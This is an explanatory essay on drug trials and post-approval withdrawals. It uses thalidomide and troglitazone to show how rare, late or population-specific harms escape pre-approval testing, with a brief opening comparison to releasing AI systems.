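# Drugs withdrawn after approval: the harms their trials missed, and what they imply for judging AI by its consequences

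## How drugs are tested before approval, and what approval leaves unknown

Before a medicine goes on sale, its developer tests it in animals and then in people, and a government regulator decides from the results whether to approve it. Nobody can predict from a molecule's structure everything it will do in a human body, so the developer gives the drug to a few people, then to more, and judges it by what happens to them. Some AI companies now take roughly this approach to releasing systems whose outputs people cannot check directly. Most approved drugs stay on the market, but some turn out to injure or kill people, and the maker or a regulator then withdraws them from sale.

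### From animals to phase 3

Researchers test drugs on animals first. Biotility, a University of Florida programme, describes these studies as usually not very large, though they must yield detailed information on dosing and toxicity. Researchers use them to choose a starting dose for humans and to rule out drugs that are plainly poisonous. Liver damage forces more withdrawals of new drugs than damage to any other organ. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reports in *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009) that preclinical testing generally catches drugs that, like carbon tetrachloride, harm the liver of anyone who takes enough. But most of the drugs that went on to cause severe liver injury in patients had shown no clear liver toxicity in animals. Their effect seemed to depend on some peculiarity of the individual patient, and as of 2009 nobody had found a trait that reliably predicted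 it.

A US developer then applies to the FDA for permission to test the drug in people. The agency has 30 days to agree or impose a "clinical hold", which it rarely does. The trials then run in phases, each larger than the last.

The FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, describes phase 1 trials as lasting several months and enrolling 20 to 100 people. Most participants are healthy volunteers, but cancer drugs are tested in cancer patients from the start. Researchers adjust the dose to learn how much the body tolerates. The endpoints (the outcomes a trial is designed to measure) are short-term, such as acute side effects and how the body processes the drug. About 70% of drugs move on to phase 2.

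Phase 2 trials enroll up to several hundred patients with the disease and last from several months to two years. Much of the work is finding the right dose. RAPS's *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations*, a textbook from a professional society for regulatory staff, describes late phase 2 as a search for the dose that keeps the benefit with the fewest side effects. These trials also add safety data, but they are too small to show whether the drug helps. About a third of drugs get past phase 2.

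In phase 3, developers try to prove a drug's benefit in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. This phase also supplies most of the safety data. Between 25% and 30% of the drugs that reach it go further. Combined with the pass rates for phases 1 and 2, this means that only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 pass all three phases, so a drug that is later withdrawn has already passed tests that most drugs fail.

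The FDA tells patients that phase 3 results are "more likely to show long-term or rare side effects". That is true compared with phase 2, but the number of subjects is still small. The FDA says a typical application for approval covers 1,000 to 3,000 people. A four-year trial also may not keep any one patient on the drug for that long.

### The minimum for long-term drugs

Regulators share a minimum for how many people should take a drug before approval if it is meant to be used for more than six months against a condition that does not threaten life. The minimum comes from ICH E1, a guideline from the international body that harmonises drug-testing rules. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) puts the total at about 1,500 people, including short-term users. Some 300 to 600 of them should take the drug for six months, and 100 for a full year. Japan accepted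 as few as 500 in total because it required surveillance after marketing.

The drafters described the one-year figure as largely a judgement. They had evidence, which they called incomplete, that most adverse events (harmful occurrences in someone taking a drug, whether or not the drug caused them) first appear within a few months. If none of the 100 people has a serious event in the year, the true yearly rate is probably no more than 3%, by a statistical shortcut known as the rule of three. Among a million users, a 3% rate would mean 30,000 people with a serious event each year. Events that affect about 1% of patients within three months should show up clearly. The drafters did not expect testing before approval to characterise harms rarer than 1 in 1,000.

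E1 calls for more people or more time in some cases, such as when animal data or a related drug point to late harm, when the benefit is small, or when the drug might add to an illness already common among its users. Most of these exceptions apply only if someone already suspects the harm.

The guideline is still in force. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E1 Population exposure* page has the heading "Current effective version", and the FDA's June 2026 draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, refers developers to the guideline.

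The FDA traditionally wanted two large controlled trials showing a benefit. Two of its officials, Prasad and Makary (2026), announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the default would now be one trial, backed by confirmatory evidence such as laboratory work on the drug's mechanism. Practice had already been moving that way. Kaplan (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that from 2017 new approvals were most often based on a single study.

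Prasad and Makary acknowledge the statistical case for two trials. An inert substance will pass one trial by luck about 250 times in 10,000, and two trials about 6 times. They answer that biological knowledge can now make up much of the difference. But their argument concerns whether a drug works. Detecting rare harms depends on how many people take the drug and for how long, so one trial of 3,000 people is about as informative as two of 1,500. A single trial may be large enough to prove the benefit but too small or short to judge safety. The FDA warns in its draft that developers may then need a larger, longer or additional trial. Prasad and Makary concede that, even under the two-trial default, the agency approved numerous products that later proved ineffective or had serious safety problems.

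### How to read a trial result

Suppose 30 of 1,000 people on a new drug report headaches. People who take nothing get headaches too, so that figure means little without a control group for comparison. If 28 of 1,000 people on a placebo (a dummy pill) report headaches, the drug may account for two of the 30. The background rate is how often an illness occurs in similar people who do not take the drug, here 2.8%.

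The comparison only works if the two groups are alike. Randomisation, which assigns each person to a group by chance, makes the groups similar on average, even in traits that nobody thought to record. In a trial of 2,000 people that includes 400 smokers, about 200 smokers will end up in each group. Researchers usually also hide from patients and doctors who is taking what, so that their expectations do not affect what they report.

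Some trials use an older drug as the control. The European Medicines Agency points out that such a trial allows no direct assessment of the background rate. If 20 in 1,000 people on the new drug have heart attacks, compared with 10 in 1,000 on the old one, the new drug may cause ten or the old drug may prevent ten, and the trial alone cannot show which.

A trial's endpoints can be clinical or surrogate. A clinical endpoint records how patients feel, function or survive. In the Heart Protection Study, a large trial of the cholesterol-lowering statin simvastatin, total deaths fell by 13%. A surrogate endpoint is a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about. LDL cholesterol is one example, which another statin, atorvastatin, lowers by 26% to 60%. Psaty, Furberg and colleagues give both figures in a review, *Potential for Conflict of Interest* (2004). The FDA first approved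 statins for lowering cholesterol, before anyone knew whether this would improve health. Surrogates let researchers study fewer people for less time, which also leaves them with less evidence about safety.

The same review gives figures for rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can end in kidney failure and death. In the long trials of four statins, 33,683 people took a statin, for a total of 151,000 person-years. Person-years are the number of people multiplied by the years researchers observed each of them, so 1,000 people over two years count the same as 2,000 people over one. Eight people on statins developed rhabdomyolysis, a rate of 5.3 per 100,000 person-years. The background rate, measured among the 33,623 people on placebo, was 3.3 per 100,000, based on 5 cases in 150,000 person-years.

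Dividing the first rate by the second gives the relative risk:

$$\frac{8/151{,}000}{5/150{,}000} \approx 1.59$$

The observed risk was 59% higher with statins, but that difference comes from only three extra cases and could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk runs from 0.52 to 4.86. This is roughly the range of true relative risks compatible with the data, and it includes 1, which means no effect.

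Psaty and colleagues read this as no appreciable increase. It could also be read as showing that 67,000 people, followed for about four and a half years on average, were too few to rule out a more than fourfold increase. Even at the top of the interval, though, the rate would be only about 16 cases per 100,000 person-years. Regulators had far less data at approval, several thousand person-years for each statin. At the rate in the long trials, 5,000 person-years of treatment would produce about a quarter of one case.

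### What approval asserts

The FDA notes that all drugs have adverse effects, so a "safe" drug is one whose benefits outweigh its risks when people use it as its label directs. FDA staff quoted by Psaty and colleagues ask whether "the demonstrated benefits outweigh the known risks". This test covers only known risks, and the FDA accepts, in a summary of its benefit-risk guidance, that some uncertainty is inevitable when it decides. Its first example is the frequency of rare serious adverse events.

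Psaty and colleagues list what usually remains unknown when a drug is approved, and the design of the trials explains most of it.

- Rare but serious adverse reactions, meaning harms that the drug causes or that someone suspects it of causing. Most drugs withdrawn for liver damage led to death or a transplant in at most 1 in 10,000 users, according to the FDA, so even several thousand subjects would rarely include a case.
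- Late effects, whether during treatment or after it stops. If nobody in the trials took the drug for longer than a year, the trials contain no evidence about the third year.
- Interactions with other drugs. Researchers may keep people on certain medicines out of a trial for their own protection. After approval, doctors may prescribe the combination anyway.
- Effects in pregnancy. Only in 2025 did the ICH put out for consultation a draft guideline on including pregnant and breastfeeding people in trials. RAPS reported the view of Julia Djonova, of the Swiss regulator Swissmedic, that it would fill a "much-needed void" in understanding how drugs work in them.
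- Differences by age, sex or race. If a tenth of 1,500 subjects are over 75, that is 150 people, and a reaction that strikes 1 in 200 of them has nearly an even chance of not appearing at all.

When a drug is approved on a surrogate endpoint, part of its benefit also remains unknown. Trials with thousands of patients established what researchers called a "reliable safety profile" for one statin, pravastatin, about ten years after the FDA first approved it.

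### What a regulator can do afterwards

Once a drug is on sale, evidence of new harms often begins with spontaneous reports, which are submitted voluntarily, usually by clinicians or patients. If the evidence is convincing, a regulator can respond in several ways. The mildest are changes to the label, the official prescribing information. In increasing order of severity, these are a newly listed adverse reaction, a warning, and a contraindication, which tells doctors that certain patients must not take the drug. The regulator can also call for further studies or a formal risk-management programme, which may, for instance, restrict who can prescribe the drug. *FDA issues final Guidance on Benefit-Risk Assessment*, a trade-press summary, mentions both options alongside labelling. A stronger response is the boxed warning, the most prominent warning that a US label can carry, and the strongest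 is withdrawal.

Each step up takes more away from patients whom the drug helps, which is a reason to start low. But the lower steps protect patients only if doctors read the label and change what they prescribe. The label of the cholesterol drug cerivastatin was changed at least four times between July 1998 and April 2001, and its maker still had to withdraw the drug in August 2001.

Boxed warnings and market withdrawals occur regularly. Psaty and colleagues report that of 548 new drugs the FDA approved between 1975 and 1999, 45 received a boxed warning and 16 left the market. The total was 56 drugs, or about one in ten, so five must have done both. The eventual share is probably higher, because problems with drugs approved in the last years of that period had had little time to appear.

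Psaty and colleagues also found that US rules required companies to collect, review and report suspected adverse reactions, but did not make clear who had to initiate a label change or a new study. More than half of the trials that companies had promised as a condition of approval had not begun.

### Four withdrawn drugs

In four well-known withdrawals, testing missed the harm for a different reason each time. Thalidomide, a sedative that some women took for morning sickness, caused severe malformations in children whose mothers took it early in pregnancy. Troglitazone, a diabetes drug, caused liver failure in a small fraction of its users. Rofecoxib, a painkiller for arthritis, raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. The statin cerivastatin caused severe muscle breakdown (rhabdomyolysis) far more often than other statins did, especially at high doses or when taken with gemfibrozil, another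 drug for blood fats. Thalidomide went on sale in the 1950s, before the modern system of phased trials existed, but the other three drugs went through that system.

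## Harm to people and outcomes no trial examined: thalidomide

A trial can reveal harm only to the kinds of people who take part in it, and only if someone records the outcome. Thalidomide did its worst damage to embryos a few weeks after conception, and it went on sale before anyone had established how it affected them. Vargesson (2015) reports in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* that over 10,000 children had severe malformations. About 30% to 40% of affected babies died, according to Asatsuma-Okumura, Ito and Handa (2020) in *Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide*.

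### How the drug reached pregnant women

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide as a sleeping pill in October 1957. The drug looked remarkably safe because animals could swallow large doses without ill effects, although they also absorbed it poorly. West Germany did not require clinical trials, and the historian Toine Pieters explains in Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* that the main evidence for a new drug was what individual doctors had observed in their own patients. Vargesson, Hooper and colleagues (2023) write in *Thalidomide upper limb embryopathy* that nobody screened the drug in humans before regulators licensed it.

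The exact tests Grünenthal ran are still in dispute. The company maintains that it followed the standards of the time. None of these accounts describes a pre-launch study in pregnant animals or in women early in pregnancy.

A Grünenthal employee took samples of the drug home to his pregnant wife, and on 25 December 1956, nine months before the launch, she gave birth to a girl without ears. This one early case proves little, since children are sometimes born without ears when the mother has taken no drug.

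Thalidomide seemed so harmless that West Germans could buy it without a prescription, according to the historian Warsh (2018). It also relieved nausea, and doctors began to recommend it for morning sickness. According to Vargesson, doctors gave these patients free samples, and advertising presented the drug as completely safe. In West Germany, only aspirin sold better. Companies eventually sold thalidomide in 46 countries, and nobody knows how many pregnant women took it.

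### Why a larger trial would not have helped

Thalidomide causes visible malformations when a woman takes it between about day 20 and day 36 after fertilisation. Researchers worked out this window by asking parents and their doctors when the mother had taken the drug, then matching the dates to the child's injuries. Asatsuma-Okumura and colleagues associate days 20 to 24 with missing outer ears, the days after 24 with damage to the arms and eyes, and the days after 27 with damage to the legs. Morning sickness can begin around this time, so women were taking the drug for nausea when it was most dangerous.

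A single 50 mg tablet was enough to cause harm in up to half of the pregnancies in which it was taken within the window, and some researchers suspect that the drug harmed almost every embryo exposed during that time. The mother might notice only drowsiness. Exposure before the window could cause a miscarriage.

Tests on the usual laboratory animals would have been reassuring. Kowalski, Caldas-Garcia and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative Genomics Identifies Putative Interspecies Mechanisms Underlying Crbn-Sall4-Linked Thalidomide Embryopathy*, report that mice did not develop the typical malformations even at 4,000 mg per kilogram of body weight. Humans are sensitive at 0.5 mg per kilogram, a dose 8,000 times smaller. For a 60 kg woman, that is 30 mg, less than one tablet. Rats also resist the drug, but rabbits, monkeys, chickens and zebrafish are susceptible.

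Rodents resist thalidomide partly because of differences in cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction. When thalidomide binds to human cereblon, the cell destroys proteins it would otherwise keep, probably including some that limbs need to form. Rodent cereblon differs slightly, which blocks some of this effect. But when researchers gave mice a more human-like version, thalidomide killed fetuses without deforming their limbs. In 2020, Asatsuma-Okumura and colleagues therefore still called rodents' resistance a mystery.

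If Grünenthal had run a modern phase 3 trial with 3,000 adults, none of them pregnant, it would have found no malformed children. A trial of 30,000 such adults would have found none either. By the rule of three, zero cases among 30,000 people suggests a true rate below 1 in 10,000, but that limit applies only to people like those in the trial, and so not to pregnant women.

A very small trial in the right group would have been enough. If the drug harms half of the pregnancies exposed in the window, the chance that ten such pregnancies include at least one harmed child is

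$$1 - (1/2)^{10} \approx 0.999$$

Even if the drug harmed only a fifth of exposed pregnancies, a study of ten would include at least one case about nine times in ten. But the study would have to give the drug early enough in pregnancy. The William S. Merrell Company, which planned to sell thalidomide in the United States, did have one study in pregnant women, but it gave them the drug late in pregnancy to make them more comfortable, long after the child's limbs had formed.

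A long trial in ordinary adults would probably have found a different harm, peripheral neuritis. Some people who took thalidomide for months developed this nerve injury, which causes pain, tingling and numbness in the hands and feet and can be permanent. Finding it in a trial would not have given doctors direct evidence about embryos, but it would have discredited the claim that the drug was non-toxic. In the United States, the nerve injuries led a regulator to ask about pregnancy.

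### How Lenz and McBride found the cause

The most recognisable injury was phocomelia, in which the long bones of a limb are short or missing and the hand or foot grows close to the trunk. Fewer than 1 in 100,000 babies normally have it. In April 1961 the wife of Karl Schulte-Hillen, a German law student, gave birth to a son with shortened arms. Schulte-Hillen's sister had given birth to a baby with similar arms six weeks earlier. He consulted Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician and geneticist in Hamburg, who at first thought the cause was probably genetic, a sensible guess given two cases in one family.

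Lenz and Schulte-Hillen then looked for more cases. They learned of 20 babies born without arms at one hospital in Münster and 13 more in two neighbouring towns. At the normal rate, it would take more than three million births to produce 33 such cases. When they placed newspaper advertisements that summer, they received reports from all over the country.

Lenz sent questionnaires to the parents and their doctors. About 20% of the mothers reported taking thalidomide, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. When he asked again about the drug by name, the figure rose to half. People easily forget taking a sleeping pill, and makers also combined thalidomide with aspirin for coughs and colds, so some mothers may not have known they had taken it.

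The fact that half the mothers of malformed babies had taken thalidomide is evidence against the drug only if far fewer mothers of healthy babies had taken it. East Germany, where thalidomide was not on sale, seemed to have no epidemic, which also suggested that the drug was the cause. The most convincing evidence came later, when the malformations stopped appearing after the drug left the market.

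In Australia, the obstetrician William McBride independently linked thalidomide to malformations from far fewer cases. He delivered three babies with serious malformations within a few weeks and realised that all three mothers had taken the drug. He warned Distillers, the British company that sold it, but the warning had no effect at the time.

Lenz told Grünenthal of his suspicion on 15 November 1961 and announced it at a meeting of paediatricians on 20 November. Grünenthal withdrew the drug before the end of the month. Distillers did the same in Britain, and by 1962 most other countries had followed.

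Almost five years had passed since the birth at Christmas 1956, and four since the launch. Some delay was unavoidable because a child exposed on day 30 is born nearly eight months later. Even if a doctor had recognised the first cases immediately, women would already have been taking the drug for months. For the same reason, affected babies continued to be born until mid-1962.

Much of the remaining delay arose because nobody was compiling birth records across the country. Phocomelia occurs naturally, so a doctor who saw one case had little reason to suspect an epidemic. In September 1961 a doctor named Wiedemann published a paper on 27 malformed babies. He ruled out infections and hormonal disorders and concluded that a toxic substance was the cause, but he could not identify it. According to Scientific American, he believed Americans were taking thalidomide widely, which seemed to rule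 it out as the cause.

Another German investigator, H. Weicker, made the same mistake. He wrote to American hospitals to ask whether they had seen more of these births, and only those in Cincinnati, Merrell's home city, had. But Weicker believed thalidomide was on sale throughout the United States, so he discounted the Cincinnati cases. Merrell told American regulators that doctors in Europe would have noticed any problem.

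Lenz and McBride could link the malformation to thalidomide because it was so rare and distinctive. If thalidomide had only doubled the rate of a common defect, three cases in a few weeks would not have stood out to McBride. Thalidomide also caused miscarriages, which are common, and nobody has ever counted them. Milder injuries may have escaped notice too, because doctors based their diagnostic criteria on the worst-affected children.

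### Kelsey's refusal

Merrell applied on 12 September 1960 to sell thalidomide in the United States under the name Kevadon. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had just joined the FDA. If the agency raised no objection within 60 days, approval was automatic. On 10 November, just before the deadline, Kelsey wrote that the application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period.

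In an oral history for the FDA, Kelsey recalled that all three reviewers had found problems. The chemist could read German and spotted errors in Merrell's translations. The pharmacologist suspected that animals tolerated the drug because they absorbed so little of it. Kelsey objected to the clinical evidence, which consisted of about thirty doctors' reports, mostly testimonials. Her husband, also a pharmacologist, read part of the application and wrote of its claim that thalidomide had no lethal dose, "No other substance can make that claim," according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

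Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, describing nerve symptoms in four patients who had each taken thalidomide nightly for more than a year. Florence had told Distillers about the problem in February 1959, and the company was putting warnings on its labels by August 1960, a month before Merrell applied to the FDA. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had also seen the letter but did not mention it until Kelsey asked.

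The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy. Three or four months of the drug could injure an adult's nerves, and a fetus might be exposed for up to nine. She was also worried because doctors had recently learned that the antibiotic chloramphenicol was especially toxic to very small babies, and that certain hormones given to prevent miscarriage had partly masculinised some baby girls. During the Second World War, Kelsey had found that rabbit embryos could not break down the malaria drug quinine at all, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of ‘Thalidomide Babies’*.

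Merrell would not run a study in pregnancy, but offered to put a warning on the label. Such a warning can fail. In Brazil, where doctors use thalidomide to treat complications of leprosy, the package later carried a pictogram forbidding use in pregnancy, and some people thought it meant the pills were a contraceptive.

In early September 1961, Merrell brought its investigators to a conference to press its case. Criticism of the FDA there ended when someone asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy and nobody had the data. Later that month, Murray was still asking for a release date, hoping to sell the drug by Christmas. Kelsey again cited the possible effect on a fetus in a memo of 26 September, which appears in KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019).

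Kelsey did not foresee that thalidomide would cause missing limbs, and she recalled being surprised by the news from Germany. Her reasoning about long exposure was also wrong, since a single tablet could do the damage. But she did not have to predict the harm correctly to refuse the drug. The law required evidence that a drug was safe, and Merrell had none for early pregnancy. Kelsey was still withholding approval when the evidence of harm arrived from abroad in November 1961.

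### Merrell's samples

Merrell was already distributing thalidomide across the United States without approval. The law then let companies distribute a new drug for testing and set few rules for supervising the tests. Merrell told many doctors that approval was close and that they did not need to worry much about keeping records. It gave the FDA the names of only 30 or 40 investigators. The full list, which the agency obtained in April 1962, had more than 1,000.

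The published counts do not all agree:

| | FDA sources | *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide* |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors supplied | Over 1,000 (Kelsey); over 1,200 (John Swann, FDA historian) | Over 1,200 |
| Tablets | No figure given | Over 2.5 million |
| Patients | 15,000 to 20,000 (Swann) | About 20,000 |
| Pregnant patients | Over 600 (Swann) | At least 207 |
| Affected births | 10 from Merrell's drug, 7 or more from drug obtained abroad (Kelsey) | 17, all from Merrell's drug |

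Kelsey's breakdown of the births is better because FDA inspectors interviewed each doctor in person. The two figures for pregnant patients are harder to reconcile, and both may be too low because there are so few records.

These 20,000 patients were several times as many as in a typical modern application for approval, but hardly anyone collected results, so almost nothing was learned from giving them the drug. Proper follow-up would have made the harm unmistakable. Among 600 pregnancies, the expected number of babies with phocomelia is 0.006, and the FDA found ten. One of Merrell's own investigators had delivered deformed babies, according to FDA records.

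The missing records also slowed the recall. On 5 December 1961 Merrell warned the investigators it had named to the FDA. It did not write to all the others until the following year, and it withdrew its application on 8 March 1962. Merrell reported the recall complete only in July, almost eight months after the German withdrawal.

### The 1962 law and testing in two species

The news about the samples broke a long deadlock in Congress over drug regulation. Lawmakers unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in 1962, and the FDA issued detailed rules for experimental drugs in 1963. A company now had to give the agency its animal data, its trial plans and its investigators' names before testing a drug in people, and it had to report alarming side effects at once. Investigators had to keep records and obtain patients' consent. A drug could no longer reach the market just because a deadline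 had passed.

The amendments also required proof that a drug works, which would not have stopped thalidomide because it was an effective sedative. The rules on records and disclosure would have made Merrell's sampling campaign illegal and might have exposed the birth defects within a much smaller group.

Critics said the law held back new drugs and raised prices. The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the amendments and 15.7 a year in the following decade. These figures alone don't show how many of the missing drugs would have helped anyone.

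Animal testing also changed. Developers now normally give a new drug to pregnant animals of two species, usually rats and rabbits, while the offspring's organs are forming. Testing thalidomide this way would have revealed the harm in rabbits but not in rats. How closely a species is related to humans does not reliably predict whether it will respond. A study of bushbabies, which are primates, found no malformations, though it included only four animals. Chickens, which are much more distantly related to humans, do develop limb defects.

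Vargesson points out that the disaster has not been repeated since testing came to include several animal species. These tests may be much of the reason, but doctors also became far more careful about giving drugs to pregnant women.

### Keeping pregnant women out of trials

The same caution keeps pregnant women out of most trials. The British medicines regulator MHRA (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of UK trials include pregnant women, and that only 33% of UK trials approved from 2019 to 2023 included women who could become pregnant. *Update on ICH Guidelines E21 & E22*, a trade-press article, reports that researchers also frequently withdraw participants who become pregnant during a trial.

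Excluding pregnant women from a trial protects embryos while the trial lasts. When the drug goes on sale, its label has little information about pregnancy, but pregnant women take it anyway, some because they need treatment for a chronic illness and others because they don't yet know they are pregnant. The risk has then moved from a few closely watched volunteers to many more women, and possibly nobody is monitoring them.

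Thalidomide complicates the arguments both for and against including pregnant women in drug trials. A trial with 20 women in the critical window of pregnancy might have injured ten children, but it could have spared thousands. Those ten would have suffered for a test of a sleeping pill, and they could not have consented to it. Most drugs are far less dangerous, and researchers can reduce the risk by finishing the animal studies first. Excluding pregnant women from trials of a drug they need does not prevent them from taking it. The argument for including them is much weaker for a drug they could easily do without.

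The ICH set up an expert group for its E21 guideline in June 2023 and endorsed a draft, *Inclusion of Pregnant and Breastfeeding Women in Clinical Trials*, in May 2025. RAPS's *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* reports that the guideline was still in progress when the ICH met in June 2026. Another trade-press article, *EMA Publishes Comments on ICH E21*, reports that the final version is not expected until early 2028.

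Even trials that include pregnant women will be too small to find some harms. If 300 women take a drug early in pregnancy and none of their babies has a particular defect, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. A trial of that size would easily have detected thalidomide's harm, but it would probably miss a drug that caused the defect in 1 of every 1,000 pregnancies. Jardine and de Bruijn (2026), in *Towards improving the safety of medication use in pregnancy*, suggest that observational studies, which follow women already taking a drug, may be the quickest way to fill the gap. These studies can cover many more pregnancies, but they don't assign treatment at random. Women who take an epilepsy drug, for instance, have epilepsy, unlike most other pregnant women, and the condition may also affect the pregnancy.

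## Harm too rare for the number of people tested: troglitazone

Troglitazone caused liver failure in very few of its users, whereas thalidomide injured so many of the embryos it reached that ten pregnancies would probably have exposed the harm. Troglitazone's American maker, Warner-Lambert, tested it in the right people, mostly adults with type 2 diabetes, and its investigators checked their livers. None of the 2,510 people who took it in the North American trials developed liver failure. About 1.92 million Americans then took the drug. The FDA eventually attributed 94 liver failures to it, 66 of them fatal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hidden Risks, Lethal Truths* (2002).

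### The chance of seeing one case

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in a fraction $p$ of its users. Each user escapes with probability $1-p$, and if the cases are independent, all $n$ people in a trial escape with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of seeing at least one case is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the true rate of a harm is 1 in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has a 26% chance of including at least one case, so about three out of four such trials would include none.

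For a 95% chance of at least one case, $(1-p)^n$ has to equal 0.05. Taking logarithms gives $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$. The numerator is almost exactly −3, and for small $p$ the denominator is very close to $-p$, so

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

This is the rule of three. The exact figures are only slightly lower:

| True rate | People needed for a 95% chance of at least one case | Chance that 3,000 people include at least one case |
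|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 26% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 3% |

Used in reverse, the rule gives an upper limit of about $3/n$ for the true rate when none of $n$ people has the event. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) made this point to surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. None of the 2,510 people tested on troglitazone had liver failure, so the true rate could still have been as high as 1 in 837. Among 1.92 million users, that rate would mean about 2,300 liver failures.

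The formula assumes that researchers observe everyone properly and for long enough. In the troglitazone trials, the median time from starting the drug to the peak of an abnormal liver test was 121 days. Someone who took the drug for a month therefore provided much less evidence than the formula assumes.

Even if a trial includes a case of liver injury, it may not show that the drug caused it. Drug injury can look like almost any other liver disease, and no blood test or biopsy identifies it for certain. Senior (2014), in *Evolution of the Food and Drug Administration Approach to Liver Safety Assessment*, explains that doctors have to diagnose it by ruling out viruses, alcohol, autoimmune disease and other causes. One thoroughly investigated case can still be strong evidence, because acute liver failure with no other explanation affects fewer than one person in a million each year. But often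 the investigation is incomplete, or the patient also drank or had gallstones, so the cause remains open to dispute.

Two or three cases are harder to dismiss than one, but finding them takes a larger trial. A trial needs about $4.7/p$ people for a 95% chance of at least two cases, and about $6.3/p$ for the same chance of at least three. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that means 47,000 and 63,000 people.

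### What the trials found

Troglitazone, sold as Rezulin, was the first of a new class of drugs that help the body respond to its own insulin. Its proven benefit was lower blood sugar, a surrogate endpoint. Nobody had shown that it prevented the blindness, amputations and strokes that diabetes can cause.

Investigators in the trials measured ALT, an enzyme that leaks into the blood from injured liver cells. A later version of the drug's label, reproduced in *Warnings from new Rezulin package liner*, reports ALT above three times the upper limit of normal in 48 of 2,510 patients on troglitazone (1.9%) and 3 of 475 on placebo (0.6%). Nineteen of the troglitazone patients exceeded eight times the limit, and five exceeded thirty times. Investigators took 20 patients off the drug, and two of these developed jaundice, which later went away. Liver biopsies from one of the patients with jaundice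 and from another patient on troglitazone were both consistent with a drug reaction.

The relative risk of an abnormal test was about 3, but there were only three placebo cases, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.95 to 9.7 and chance could not quite be ruled out. The size of the increases was more worrying. LiverTox (2018), a US government reference on drugs and the liver, cites reviews in which ALT exceeded ten times the limit in 12 of the 2,510 troglitazone patients and in no placebo patients.

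Raised liver enzymes alone are still a poor predictor of severe liver injury. Tacrine raises them in as many as half of patients, and statins, aspirin and heparin raise them too, yet according to the FDA these drugs rarely or never cause severe liver injury. Most people's livers adapt, sometimes while they are still taking the drug. To distinguish troglitazone from tacrine, reviewers needed evidence that the injury had impaired the liver's function, which the two cases of jaundice provided.

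### Hy's law and the forecast it gives

Jaundice is a yellowing of the skin and eyes caused by bilirubin, a waste product that the liver normally removes from the blood. The liver has a lot of spare capacity for this. If a drug has injured so many liver cells that bilirubin builds up, some patients will not recover.

The liver specialist Hyman Zimmerman described this pattern in a 1968 lecture and later reported that 10% to 50% of patients with it died. Robert Temple of the FDA named it "Hy's law" in 1999.

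A Hy's law case is a patient whose ALT, or a similar enzyme, exceeds three times the upper limit of normal while bilirubin exceeds twice its limit. Doctors must find no sign of a blocked bile duct and no other explanation, such as hepatitis. Mild enzyme increases should also be more common on the drug than in the control group. In large studies in Spain and Sweden, about 10% of patients with drug-induced jaundice died or needed a liver transplant. Dividing the rate of Hy's law cases by ten therefore gives a forecast of the rate of liver failure.

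Avigan (2018), in *Assessing Hepatoxicity of Drugs & Biologicals*, an FDA training course, counts both jaundiced troglitazone patients as Hy's law cases. The forecast is then

$$\frac{2}{2{,}510}\times\frac{1}{10}\approx\frac{1}{12{,}500}$$

or about 150 liver failures among 1.92 million users. At that rate, the chance that 2,510 people would include no liver failure was

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{12{,}500}\right)^{2{,}510}\approx 0.82$$

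The trials missed liver failure, as they most likely would, but they recorded its precursor. The precursor is about ten times as common, so looking for it in 2,510 people is about as informative as looking for liver failure in 25,000.

The forecast is rough because chance variation in a count of two gives a range of about 20 to 550 liver failures. That range doesn't allow for error in the factor of ten, and the FDA describes one-tenth as a minimum. Trial investigators also stopped the drug when they saw serious abnormalities, but a family doctor who ordered no tests could not have seen them.

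Still, the FDA now treats a single Hy's law case as worrying and two as highly predictive. Trials of bromfenac, a painkiller approved in the same year as troglitazone, also found two cases among 1,195 patients. The same arithmetic gives a predicted rate of about 1 in 6,000, and researchers later estimated the rate at around 1 in 10,000. Since 2004, FDA reviewers have used software based on Hy's law to screen trial data.

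### How reviewers read the warning in 1996

Zimmerman's observation had been in print for years when Warner-Lambert applied for approval in July 1996. The FDA gave the application a six-month fast-track review, its first for a diabetes pill. *The Rise and Fall of the Killer Drug Rezulin* (Los Angeles Times, 2000) reports that the medical officer in charge, John Gueriguian, concluded that the drug was unfit for approval and warned that it could harm the liver and heart. Company executives complained about his intemperate language, and a senior official, Murray Lumpkin, took him off the review in November. In a letter to Congress, the FDA (1999) declined to explain the removal, citing confidentiality, and wrote that Gueriguian had not completed his review.

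The agency's outside advisers met on 11 December without seeing his objections. Randall Whitcomb, who led diabetes research at Warner-Lambert, told them the drug's liver safety was "comparable to placebo". He put detectable liver injury at 1.1% of patients and said further data would look very similar. The advisers endorsed the drug unanimously. Eight days later the company sent the FDA the further data, in which the share of troglitazone patients with liver injury was twice as high. California Healthline's *REZULIN* reports that one adviser, Jose Cara, later said the panel would have been more cautious if it had seen those figures.

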